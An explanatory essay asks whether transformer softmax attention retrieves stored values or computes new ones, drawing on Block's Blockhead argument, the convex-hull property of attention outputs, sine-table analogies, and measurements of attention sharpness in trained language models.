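# Whether softmax attention retrieves stored values or computes new ones

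## Lookup tables and how softmax attention works

Softmax attention is the central operation of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models. A transformer breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention compares each token with the others, turns the comparisons into weights, and updates the token's vector using a weighted average of vectors that the others contribute. This is usually described in terms that suggest a database, with a "query" matched against "keys" to fetch "values". Unlike a database lookup, however, attention returns a blend of the values that may equal none of them. This raises the question of whether attention retrieves stored values or computes new ones.

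Whether softmax attention retrieves stored values or computes new ones matters mostly because of a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block described a machine that can hold any conversation by finding each reply in a giant table, and argued that it does not think. Someone who agrees with Block and hears attention described as a kind of table lookup may conclude that language models do not think either. Whether that follows depends on what a lookup table is, why Block thought his machine did not think, and what the arithmetic of attention does.

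### Lookup tables and Blockhead

A lookup table stores input-output pairs. Given an input, it finds the matching entry and returns the output stored with it. Programmers use such tables to avoid repeating calculations. For example, a program that needs many sines can calculate a list of them once and then look them up. A lookup table can therefore return only outputs that were stored beforehand, and it returns nothing for an input that has no matching entry. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a table with two records, 2 → 10 and 5 → 20. The input 5 returns 20, but the input 4 returns nothing, even though it is close to 5.

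Block's table is much bigger. He was arguing against a view derived from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the other party might type. Block asks the reader to imagine the finite set of all strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. A large, well-funded team keeps each string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense, perhaps choosing replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores these strings on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

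The machine passes the test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Later writers named it Blockhead. On a deliberately rough estimate (a hundred sentences an hour, with 10<sup>15</sup> candidates for each), the tape would need 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Nobody has to build the machine for Block's argument to work, because one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*.

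Block judges Blockhead unintelligent because it only matches and copies, which is information processing "of the most elementary sort". He also stresses that some programmer thought of every joke it makes, but he adds in a footnote that Blockhead would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come together by cosmic accident. He concludes that two systems could agree in every reply they give, and in every reply they would have given, while one is intelligent and the other is not, purely because of how they get from question to answer. He calls this doctrine psychologism.

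Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies disqualifies a system from being intelligent. He accepts that Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could be as intelligent as we are. He uses the word "richness" for what intelligent processing has and Blockhead lacks, guesses that it has something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and admits that he wishes he could say more.

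Block quotes Michael Dummett, who seems to have held that inner workings matter only so far as they make a difference to actual or possible behaviour. On that view, the mechanics of attention settle nothing about intelligence. On Block's view they do matter, but showing that a system is not a lookup table would not show that it thinks. Block also imagined a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. He thought this computer was arguably unintelligent too, even though it does an enormous amount of calculation and looks nothing up in a table of replies.

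### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and wrote its attention operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The capital letters stand for matrices, which pack many queries, keys and values together so that a computer can process them at once. For a single query $q$, with keys $k_1,\dots,k_n$ and values $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the same formula comes apart into three steps:

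$$s_i=\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Softmax attention compares a query vector with the key of each stored item. Each item also has a value, which is what it contributes to the answer. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, suspects that the names "query", "key" and "value" come from thinking of attention as a continuous version of an associative array, a data structure that returns the value for a given key.

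The score $s_i$ measures how well the query fits key $i$. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The dot product multiplies the vectors component by component and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by showing that if the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance $d_k$. In their model $d_k$ was 64, so a typical dot product would be about 8 in size, and dividing by 8 brings it to about 1.

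That matters because the next step exponentiates the scores. Two scores that differ by 8 get weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, while two that differ by 1 get a ratio of less than 3 to 1. When the weights are very lopsided, small changes in the scores barely move the output, which makes training difficult because it works by following the effects of small changes. Vaswani and colleagues suspect this is the problem but do not prove it. The division reduces sharpness, meaning how strongly the weights concentrate on the best-matching item. A newly initialised model therefore starts out blending items, whereas without the division it would be much closer to picking single ones. Training can still sharpen the weights by enlarging the queries and keys.

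The middle step applies softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, with higher scores getting more weight. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. Multiplying every score by 5 widens the gaps and concentrates the weight on the highest scores.

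The last step is the weighted sum. An attention head is one complete operation of this kind, with its own learned matrices for producing queries, keys and values. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the 2017 model.

### Two records, by hand

Suppose the store holds two records, one with key (1, 0) and value 2, and the other with key (0, 1) and value 4. The query is (0.8, 0.6), which matches neither key, so an ordinary lookup table would return nothing.

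Attention returns something. Leave out the division by $\sqrt{2}$ for now, to keep the numbers plain. The dot products are

$$0.8\times1+0.6\times0=0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times0+0.6\times1=0.6.$$

Exponentiating gives about 2.226 and 1.822, which add up to 4.048. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The output is

$$0.55\times2+0.45\times4\approx2.90.$$

(With the division by $\sqrt{2}$ it comes to about 2.93.) No record in the store contains the number 2.90, so a search could not return it.

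The same store behaves quite differently if the scores are larger. Multiplying both by a constant before the softmax gives:

| Scores multiplied by | Weight on the value 2 | Weight on the value 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.54 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 2.000000004 |

The same softmax formula can average the stored values or come close to looking one up, depending on the factor that multiplies the attention scores. At a factor of 0, the query makes no difference and the head returns the plain average of the values. At 20, the head is close to an ordinary lookup that finds the nearest key and returns its value, and at 100 the difference would be hard to notice.

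For the query (1, 0), which is identical to a stored key, the unscaled scores are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 2.54, where a lookup table would return 2. Even with larger scores, the output never quite reaches 2, because $e^{s}$ is always greater than zero and so every record keeps some weight. Real models do contain exceptions. Rounding can turn a very small weight into zero, and Vaswani and colleagues give some tokens zero weight by setting their scores to minus infinity, so the first token of a text can attend only to itself and gets back exactly its own value.

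If "lookup" means returning a stored entry exactly, softmax heads hardly ever do it, and the definition isn't very useful. If it means returning something close enough to a stored entry, the formula alone doesn't determine how often that happens, because it depends on the size of the scores in a trained model. Checking whether the output matches a stored value is also not enough to tell retrieval from computation. A head with the values 2, 3 and 4 and equal weights returns exactly 3, but it does so by averaging all three values, not by retrieving the 3.

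### Why the output never leaves the convex hull

However the scores come out, one thing is always true of the result. It is a convex combination of the values, that is, a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The proof takes two lines:

1. Each $\alpha_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ is positive, and the $\alpha_i$ sum to $\sum_i e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}=1$.
2. The output is $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$, which is then a convex combination of the $v_i$ by definition.

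The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves it the same way for any scoring function. The proof doesn't depend on dot products, learned matrices, or a meaningful query.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations, a definition that *Assessing the Memory Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) applies to attention. If each two-dimensional value is a nail in a board, the hull is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the nails, including the edge. *Queries, Keys, and Values* gives an example with values at (1, 3), (0, 0) and (4, 1), whose hull is a triangle. The query exactly matches the key for (1, 3), but the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output is about (1.0, 2.1), inside the triangle and some way from the matching value. Sharper weights would move the output towards (1, 3), but no softmax weights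 could move it outside the triangle.

If the values are 2 and 4, their convex hull is the interval between them, so the head can return 2.9 or 3.7 but not 5, whatever the query.

Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, treat the restriction to convex combinations as a handicap. They prove that no convex combination can represent exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. In a simple version of the argument, an input of 0 contributes the value $a$ and an input of 1 contributes $b$. The average is then $a$ for the inputs 0 and 0, and $b$ for 1 and 1, whatever the weights. Exclusive-or needs the same answer in both cases, so $a=b$, and the head returns that number for every input. An average can therefore produce numbers that are not in the store, but it cannot compute exclusive-or.

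How much this constraint limits models in practice is less clear. Richter and Wattenhofer trained thousands of small models on artificial tasks. In a test that varied model size, the softmax versions learned the task under a narrower range of training settings than versions without the constraint, but every design learned it under some settings. They also state that a network with several heads and layers can represent exclusive-or.

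Whether a softmax head can return zero depends on whether zero lies inside the convex hull of its values. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) claims that a head cannot return zero unless the relevant values are themselves zero, so it has no easy way to "output nothing". That holds for the values 2 and 4, but not for 3 and −3, which average to zero under equal weights.

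All of this applies to a single head. *Settling* (2026) states the same geometric fact but warns against extending it to complete transformers, because later layers apply further non-linear operations that can move a point outside the hull. People who say that transformers "can only average" have usually proved it for a single head and assumed that it holds for the whole model.

### Two things "stored" can mean

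So far "the store" has meant the keys and values available to the head, and in a language model these come from the prompt. Vaswani and colleagues specify that in self-attention, where a text attends to itself, the queries, keys and values all come from the output of the previous layer. The model multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get that token's query, key and value. The store can be large. *Queries, Keys, and Values* counts about 1.6 million key and value numbers in a single layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. But the model computes a new store for every prompt, so the records the head averages change with the prompt.

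People also use "stored" to refer to the training data, often trillions of words of text, from which the model learned those matrices and the rest of its weights. The model does not hold that text as a list that it could search. Shalizi points out that language models have somewhere between 10<sup>9</sup> and 10<sup>11</sup> weights, far too few to hold their training text. Millière and Buckner (2026) accept in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models still memorise some training passages word for word. But because this capacity is limited and models also produce text found nowhere in their training data, Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are not Blockheads in any literal sense.

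Even careful writers can easily confuse these two meanings when discussing attention. Shalizi starts his explanation with kernel regression, which estimates a new output by averaging known outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new input. The formula is right, but a reader will naturally take the known pairs to be training examples, and Shalizi's first sketch of a language model does search the training data for contexts like the present one. One problem he lists with that sketch is that the training data is no longer there to search. His revised version averages over the vectors of the current context instead.

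The word "interpolation" is also used in two senses. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* infers from the convex-hull proof that attention interpolates between values and does not extrapolate beyond them. Those values are vectors that the head has just computed from the prompt. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who says that language models only interpolate between memorised examples, which is a claim about how far a model can get from the cases it saw in training. The proof does not establish that claim.

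Blockhead's tape of replies was complete before the conversation began. A language model's weights are also fixed beforehand, but its keys and values are computed from the prompt. A critic who wants to call the model a Blockhead therefore has to argue that the weights work as a compressed table of replies. The fact that an attention head's output lies in the convex hull of the prompt's value vectors is no evidence for that. Nor does the absence of the training text show that attention doesn't retrieve values. A head whose attention weights are concentrated on one token can return that token's value vector almost unchanged, which is about as close to a lookup as softmax gets.

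## Four tests for telling retrieval from computation

Retrieval is a computation. To find a name in a list, a computer compares it with the entries, using the same logic gates it uses for long division. If "computing" only means carrying out steps on data, then attention and Blockhead both compute, and there is no dispute. Klein (2025) makes a similar point in *What do Language Models Model?* about critics who dismiss language models as mere linear algebra. By their reasoning, no computer does linear algebra either, "because it's really all just logic gates down there". The dispute therefore has to be about which kind of process produces the answer.

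*Ruling out lookup tables*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, offers a workable distinction between a lookup table and a program that "actually" calculates a function, meaning a finite program that returns the right output for every possible input. In practice, the two differ in length. A program that adds 1 to a number stays the same length however many numbers it is run on, while a table needs a new entry for every number it covers. Compressing the entries doesn't change this, because one can still point to the row for each input.

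Some commenters on the post were unconvinced. One argued that calculating a function is, for most practical purposes, just a very good way of compressing the table, and another that programs lie on a spectrum. The post's author replied by imagining two AI systems that have performed equally well so far, one using a learned rule for choosing the best move and the other a stored table of best moves. Someone who knows which is which can better predict what each will do with unfamiliar inputs. That seems a good enough reason to keep the distinction, even though many real programs mix the two.

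### A sine table with ten entries

Suppose a program stores the sines of 0°, 10°, 20° and so on up to 90°, and someone asks for the sine of 35°. A strict lookup fails because the table has no entry for 35°. Copying the entry for 30° (0.5000) or 40° (0.6428) gives an answer that is wrong by about 0.07. Averaging the two gives 0.5714, which is close to the true value of 0.5736.

A standard identity shows where the remaining error comes from:

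$$\frac{\sin 30^\circ+\sin 40^\circ}{2}=\sin 35^\circ\times\cos 5^\circ\approx0.5736\times0.9962\approx0.5714$$

The average is always the true sine multiplied by the cosine of half the gap between entries. That cosine would be about 0.99996 if the entries were one degree apart. When an angle is not halfway between entries, the program can weight the closer entry more heavily. For 33°, it takes 70% of the first value and 30% of the second and gets 0.5428, while the true value is 0.5446.

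There is a decent case that the table has become a calculator. The number 0.5714 is not stored in it, and the program now answers for every angle from 0° to 90° with an error of at most 0.004. A program that only copied the nearest entry would need about 200 entries to do as well. By the length criterion of *Ruling out lookup tables*, a program that uses ten entries to handle an unlimited number of angles is not a lookup table.

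On the other hand, all the program's information about sines is in the ten numbers. If we replaced them with the temperature at ten times of day, the same averaging step would produce plausible temperatures. The step requires only that the values change in a nearly straight line between entries, as sines do over ten degrees. The program has no answer for angles outside the table. If it extended the line through its last two entries, it would give 1.015 for the sine of 100°, but no sine is greater than 1.

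Compare a formula, with the angle $x$ in radians:

$$\sin x\approx x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}$$

For 35° this gives 0.5736, correct to four places. The formula also relies on stored numbers, 6 and 120, but they are not the sines of other angles. I think people who say that averaging a table is not calculating usually have this difference in mind, and they are right that it exists.

The case becomes harder if the program first folds every angle into the range from 0° to 90° and then averages. It can do this because the sine of 100° equals the sine of 80°, and sine repeats every 360°, with the sign flipped in the second half of each cycle. The same ten entries then give the sine of any angle to within 0.004. *Ruling out lookup tables* has a similar example, a function that squares the last digit of a whole number. A program that works out the last digit and then looks up its square in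 a small table counts as calculating, because it has a fixed length and is right for every input.

So the folded table is a calculator that contains a table, because the folding step encodes facts about circles. The unfolded table is better described as a table whose gaps are filled in by averaging, which made it more accurate without adding anything specific to sines.

### Stored answers and stored records

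The psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King discuss look-up tables in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). Their main argument, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, starts from animals such as the western scrub jay. The jay records where it hid food, what kind, when, and whether it has since emptied the hiding place. It uses these records to work out whether a hidden item has probably rotted, or how to get from one place to another. The number of such computations is, for practical purposes, infinite. Gallistel and King conclude that the brain needs a processor that can store symbols in memory, retrieve them and operate on them.

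This is an argument against storing answers, not against all storage. Ten hiding places can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders, so a bird would need an implausibly large brain to store the best order for every errand. But the records of the ten places take up little room. On this account, memory and computation work together, and the question is whether a store holds finished answers or the material for working them out. In the averaged sine table, the entry for 30° is both, because it is the answer to one question and is used to compute the answer to another.

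Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Memory*, argues that a memory can carry information forward only if that information can be recovered from its physical state. In his view, the strength of a connection between neurons fails this condition because many different experiences could have produced the same strength. An average has the same problem. If a head returns 3, the values could have been 2 and 4, or 1 and 5, and later steps can't determine which from the 3 alone. A sharply concentrated head avoids most of this loss. Gallistel was writing about synapses, not transformers, but his condition explains why the concentration of the attention weights matters.

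A network can also calculate by blending stored quantities, as a model of the desert ant shows. The ant wanders in search of food, then heads straight back to its nest, so it must have added up the legs of its journey. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, replies to Gallistel and King with a model by Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues that does this without explicit trigonometry. The model divides the compass into 36 directions, ten degrees apart. Each direction has a column of 100 memory cells, and while the ant travels that way, cells in the column switch on at random and stay on. The number of active cells in a column therefore records the distance travelled in that direction.

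When it is time for the ant to go home, the network scores each of the 36 directions. A direction gets a strong contribution from its own column, weaker ones from neighbouring columns and negative ones from the columns furthest away. The direction with the highest score is the network's estimate of the overall direction of the journey, and the ant reverses it to get home. An exact calculation would weight the columns by a cosine curve, which the network's fixed connections approximate. On paths recorded from real ants, the network's answer was off by about 20°, similar to the ants' own error.

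The scoring step is a weighted sum over stored quantities, like the last step of attention, except that attention does not allow negative weights. Nobody would call it looking up the way home, because no route home was ever stored. Mole limits his claim to this one skill and thinks something like Gallistel's view is right about more sophisticated kinds of thought.

### Averaging two sentences

It seems that Blockhead, which answers from a finished tape of conversations, can be upgraded to interpolate, like the sine table. Suppose the tape pairs "Is it raining?" with "Yes, take an umbrella", and "Is it snowing?" with "Yes, wear your boots". If the judge types "Is it sleeting?", which is not on the tape, an interpolating Blockhead would blend the two replies.

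Sentences can't be averaged directly. Averaging the code numbers of their letters gives gibberish, so the machine would have to turn each sentence into a vector, average the vectors, and turn the result back into words. These steps are easy to overlook with sines, because angles and sines are already numbers and nearby angles have similar sines.

The first conversion, from sentence to vector, is harder than it looks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a simple method, which is to give every word a vector and average the vectors in the sentence. The average ignores word order, so "a law book" and "a book law" get the same vector. So do "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", and no later choice of weights could give them different replies. A better encoder has to give such sentences different vectors while still placing "sleet"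 near "rain" and "snow". Turning the blend back into words is no easier, since there may be no sensible sentence halfway between two sensible sentences.

The encoder and decoder therefore do nearly all the processing, since the averaging between them takes only one addition and one halving per vector component. If the encoder is only a list giving a vector for each sentence on the tape, "Is it sleeting?" has no vector and the machine still can't answer it. At the other extreme, an encoder could map every question straight to the vector of its correct answer, making the lookup trivial. Describing that machine as interpolating between stored vectors would be true, but would leave out how it finds the answer. If Blockhead with interpolation has any of the "richness" that Block thought intelligence requires, that richness is in the encoder or decoder.

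### "Only interpolating" and "just kernel smoothing"

Millière and Buckner treat the idea that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence refutes it. They argue that the evidence does refute it, and that interpolation in a learned space of meanings may be what makes models flexible. Their 2026 survey describes a more sophisticated sceptic, who holds that models produce new text only by interpolating between memorised examples. Interpolation means handling cases that are similar enough to the training examples, "under an appropriate notion of similarity". The sceptic says that models do not reliably extrapolate, which means handling cases with little or no support in the training data.

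The sceptic makes two separate claims, that the model blends memorised cases and that it fails far from them. The folded sine table blends stored cases and is right everywhere, while the three-term formula fails without using any, giving about 46.5 for 360° when the answer is 0. So the sceptic's evidence that a model fails on unfamiliar problems does not show that it blends memorised cases. The second claim also depends on what counts as an "appropriate notion of similarity". An angle of 100° is outside the sine table if similarity means closeness in degrees, and well inside it if 100° and 80° count as the same case.

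Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue against the table picture. In that picture, a language model is an approximate Blockhead that relies on how often words follow one another in the training data, or at best on shallow rules of thumb. They accept that models do some of this and memorise some passages, but studies of the inner workings of models also find mechanisms that generalise. Their first example is "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then quite suddenly starts to get unseen examples right. The network usually becomes simpler by measures of complexity when this happens, as if a small program had replaced a long table.

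Someone applying the length criterion would look for this, and I find it good evidence that training can replace a table with something else. It is weaker evidence about any particular answer from a large model, since the best-known demonstrations used small networks on artificial tasks such as clock arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task, rather than where language models as a class belong.

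Shalizi, who classes attention as kernel smoothing (also called kernel regression), puts two reactions to this in one heading: "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" and "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" He has some sympathy with both. Statisticians have had the method since 1964, which he finds humbling, yet a large and able group of researchers worked on kernel methods for years and got nowhere near what language models do. The reactions are compatible, because the first is about the operation and the second is about what people have managed to build with it. If anything, the surprise is a reason to look for the explanation outside the operation, in the learned vectors it compares and the layers around it. It is fair to call one step "just" kernel smoothing, but saying the same of the whole system commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. In the version Klein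 quotes, this means denying a system some capacity merely because a less abstract description of its operations is available.

### The four tests

These cases differ in more than one way, so a single question will not sort them. Four will do better:

1. Identity: is the output one stored entry?
2. Rule: do the entries and a similarity measure alone determine the output?
3. Reach: is the output right where the stored items give no support?
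4. Provenance: did the keys and values come from a store, or did the system work them out for this input?

| Case | Identity | Rule | Reach | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockhead | Yes | Yes | No | Store |
| Sine table, nearest entry copied | Yes | Yes | No | Store |
| Sine table, neighbours averaged | No | Yes | No | Store |
| Sine table, folded and averaged | No | Only if folding counts as similarity | Yes | Store |
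| Three-term sine formula | No | No | Not far | No entries |
| Ant network | No | Yes | Works on new routes | Worked out on the journey |

If the output passes the identity test and the weights confirm it, the last step was an ordinary lookup, but this shows little about how the system found the entry. One of the commenters on *Ruling out lookup tables* imagines a program that cannot solve an equation but can check a proposed solution, so it tries every candidate until one fits. The program returns a value that was already on its list, but all the computation went into checking candidates. Failing the identity test rules out only plain copying, as the averaged sine table shows.

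The rule test identifies systems that only blend stored entries. A yes means that whatever the system gets right comes from the contents of the store and the way it measures similarity. That makes its success less impressive only when the similarity measure is simple. A measure that treats 100° as identical to 80° already contains some trigonometry, and a learned measure could contain much more. The test is meaningful only if someone writes down the measure first and doesn't adjust it afterwards to fit the answers. A no means that some further operation contributes to the output, though possibly a trivial one, such as adding 1 at the end.

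Success on the reach test is the best evidence that a system has captured a regularity and not merely a set of cases. It doesn't identify the mechanism, and no finite number of correct answers can exclude a table that includes them all unless we also know the system's size. *Ruling out lookup tables* shows that a table with $m$ different entries needs at least $m\log_2 m$ bits, because each entry needs roughly $\log_2 m$ bits to distinguish it from the others. A million-bit program that correctly answers about 31,500 different questions therefore cannot be a table, since the questions and their answers would make 63,000 entries of about 16 bits each. It might still be computing some other function that agrees with the intended one on those questions. Failing the test doesn't prove that a system is a table. The three-term formula fails for large angles although it is not a table, and Millière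 and Buckner point out that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

The provenance test, which concerns where the values came from, is the easiest to forget when attention is described as lookup. Suppose a program keeps no sine table but, when asked about 35°, uses the formula to calculate the sines of 30° and 40° and then averages them. The last step is the same as before, so the identity and rule tests give the same results, yet the program calculated its answer from scratch. Similarly, a model computes an attention head's keys and values from the prompt, so even a head that copies a single value may be copying something the model has just worked out.

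Even when a model computes value vectors afresh for each input, they may depend on very little of it. In the first layer of a transformer, a token's value vector depends only on which token it is and, in some models, on its position. One could calculate all these vectors in advance and store them in a table of manageable size without changing the head's output. From the second layer on, the vectors also depend on the other tokens in the prompt, so the table would need an entry for every possible text.

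## Measuring whether an attention head picks one item or averages many

The identity test asks whether an output is one stored entry. Softmax leaves some weight on every item, so a head rarely passes exactly, and the practical question is how close it comes. Suppose the best-matching item gets a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and no value vector is longer than $M$. Then

$$\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i v_i-v_1\Big\|=\Big\|\sum_{i\ge 2}\alpha_i(v_i-v_1)\Big\|\le 2\varepsilon M,$$

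because two vectors of length at most $M$ differ by at most $2M$. A head with 99% of its weight on one item therefore returns that item's value with an error of at most 2% of $M$. For most purposes that is a lookup.

### Three measures of spread

The largest weight is the simplest measure, but it doesn't show how the head divides the remaining weight. Entropy takes all the weights into account:

$$H=-\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\alpha_i$$

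The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 when one item has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ items share it equally. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted items that would have that entropy, which is easier to picture. The maximum entropy rises with the length of the text, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides the entropy by $\ln n$ to put short and long texts on the same scale from 0 to 1.

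The third measure is a count. Add up the weights from the largest down and see how many items it takes to reach 90% of the total. *CRISP* (2026), which proposes a faster way to process long prompts, relies on the fact that heads with low entropy usually need few tokens to cover most of the weight. The link is loose, though, as four invented heads reading 1,000 tokens show:

| How the head divides its weight | Largest weight | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal items | Tokens needed for 90% |
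|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one token, the rest evenly over 999 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Evenly over three tokens | 0.33 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.5 on one token, the rest evenly over 999 | 0.50 | 4.15 | 63 | 801 |
| Evenly over all 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1,000 | 900 |

The top two heads have almost the same entropy, but one nearly returns a single value and the other returns an average of three. For the head that puts half its weight on one token, the measures give 0.5, 63 and 801, all of them correct. The largest weight is the most directly relevant to the identity test, and the other two measure how much a head blends values when it fails that test.

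### How far ahead the best match has to be

Let $g$ be the gap between the best and second-best scores, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and any other scaling. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_1}$ gives the weight on the best item:

$$\alpha_1=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ge2}e^{-(s_1-s_i)}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}$$

If $g\ge\ln\frac{n-1}{\varepsilon}$, then $(n-1)e^{-g}\le\varepsilon$, and the weight is at least $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$, which is more than $1-\varepsilon$. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves the same bound.

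For a weight of 99%, the gap must be about 6.8 with 10 items, 11.5 with 1,000 and 18.4 with a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of items adds 2.3. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the other items tie for second place. If only one other item scores near the top, a gap of 4.6 is enough. In the two-record store described earlier, the gap was 0.2, so the scores had to be multiplied by 23.

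Sharpening the weights does not make a head pick one item when two items tie for the highest score. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* covers the case in which the top two scores are close and the rest are far behind. If the top two scores differ by $g$, the top item gets about $1/(1+e^{-g})$ of the weight and the second gets nearly all the rest. When $g=0$, each gets about half, however large the scores, so a head with tied keys and the values 2 and 4 returns about 3. A text that mentions the same person twice may well produce keys with nearly tied scores, but averaging does little harm if the two values are also similar.

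### What trained heads do

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, counted heads in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They had shown that attention matches the update rule of an associative memory with a particular energy function, and they wanted to know whether BERT's heads retrieve single items or averages. For each head they found the smallest number of weights that add up to 0.90, repeated this over many texts and took the median. They then compared the median with the number of tokens, $N$:

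| Class | Median count | With 512 tokens | Where it is common in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Above $N/2$ | Above 256 | Lower layers, especially the first |
| II | Above $N/8$, up to $N/2$ | Above 64, up to 256 | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III | Above $N/32$, up to $N/8$ | Above 16, up to 64 | Last layers |
| IV | Up to $N/32$ | Up to 16 | Layers 6 to 8 |

The classification is too coarse for the identity test, because class IV includes heads that average 16 tokens along with any that pick one. It is more informative about class I, at the other end. Ramsauer and colleagues suggested that averages whose weights depend only on token position could replace class I heads. If that is right, those heads are not looking anything up, since their queries have almost no effect.

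Ramsauer and colleagues also followed a smaller BERT model through 1.45 million training steps. Many heads in the middle layers moved into class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, around when the model's predictions improved sharply, and then hardly changed. They left open whether this sharpening of attention was useful or a harmful side effect. Since lopsided weights are hard to train, a head that sharpens early may get stuck.

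BERT is old, and unlike most current language models, it lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Newer measurements match the BERT results for the first layer. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counted how many tokens cover 75% of the attention weight in hundreds of Wikipedia samples and found that the weight was least concentrated in the first layer. *ProxyAttn* (2025) found the same in one of Meta's openly released Llama language models reading 8,000 tokens. In the layers above, the heads mostly favoured the same tokens and differed mainly in how many they included.

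Heads also differ in how much their entropy varies across queries. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes some heads whose entropy stays below a tiny value, such as 0.00001, whatever the query. At that entropy, all tokens except the top one share less than a millionth of the weight, which is about as close to passing the identity test as softmax allows. In other heads the entropy changes with the query, so one head can copy a single value at one point in a text and blend many at another.

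A head with low entropy, meaning it puts most of its weight on a few tokens, is not necessarily matching content. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) examined the small model Qwen3-0.6B on 11 tasks. Three heads had low entropy on every task, and they gave most of their weight to tokens very close to the current one. Four heads in the first two layers had high entropy on every task, but they picked out tokens that mattered to the reasoning wherever those tokens were, which fits the usual idea of lookup better.

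### The first token

Much of the sharpness of attention in current models comes from the many heads that put a large share of their weight on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Because of these sinks, *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) scores the weight on the first token separately from entropy.

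*Contribution Weights* (2026) shows how much this matters, using the average entropy over all layers and heads of three LLaMA models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, with the equivalent number of equal items in brackets, the results were:

| What the entropy measures | All tokens | First token left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.21 (3.4) | 2.61 (13.6) |
| Weights adjusted for the value vectors | 2.30 (10.0) | 2.58 (13.2) |
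| Weights adjusted also for how well each value lines up with the output | 1.79 (6.0) | 2.27 (9.7) |

Measured by raw attention weights, the average head seems to attend to three or four tokens, or nearly 14 if the first token is excluded. Adjusting for the value vectors changes the count a lot when the first token is included and hardly at all when it isn't. The simplest explanation is that the first token's value vector is short, so the token adds little to the output despite its large weight. These figures are all averages, so a mixture of very sharp and very flat heads could produce them just as well as a set of similar heads.

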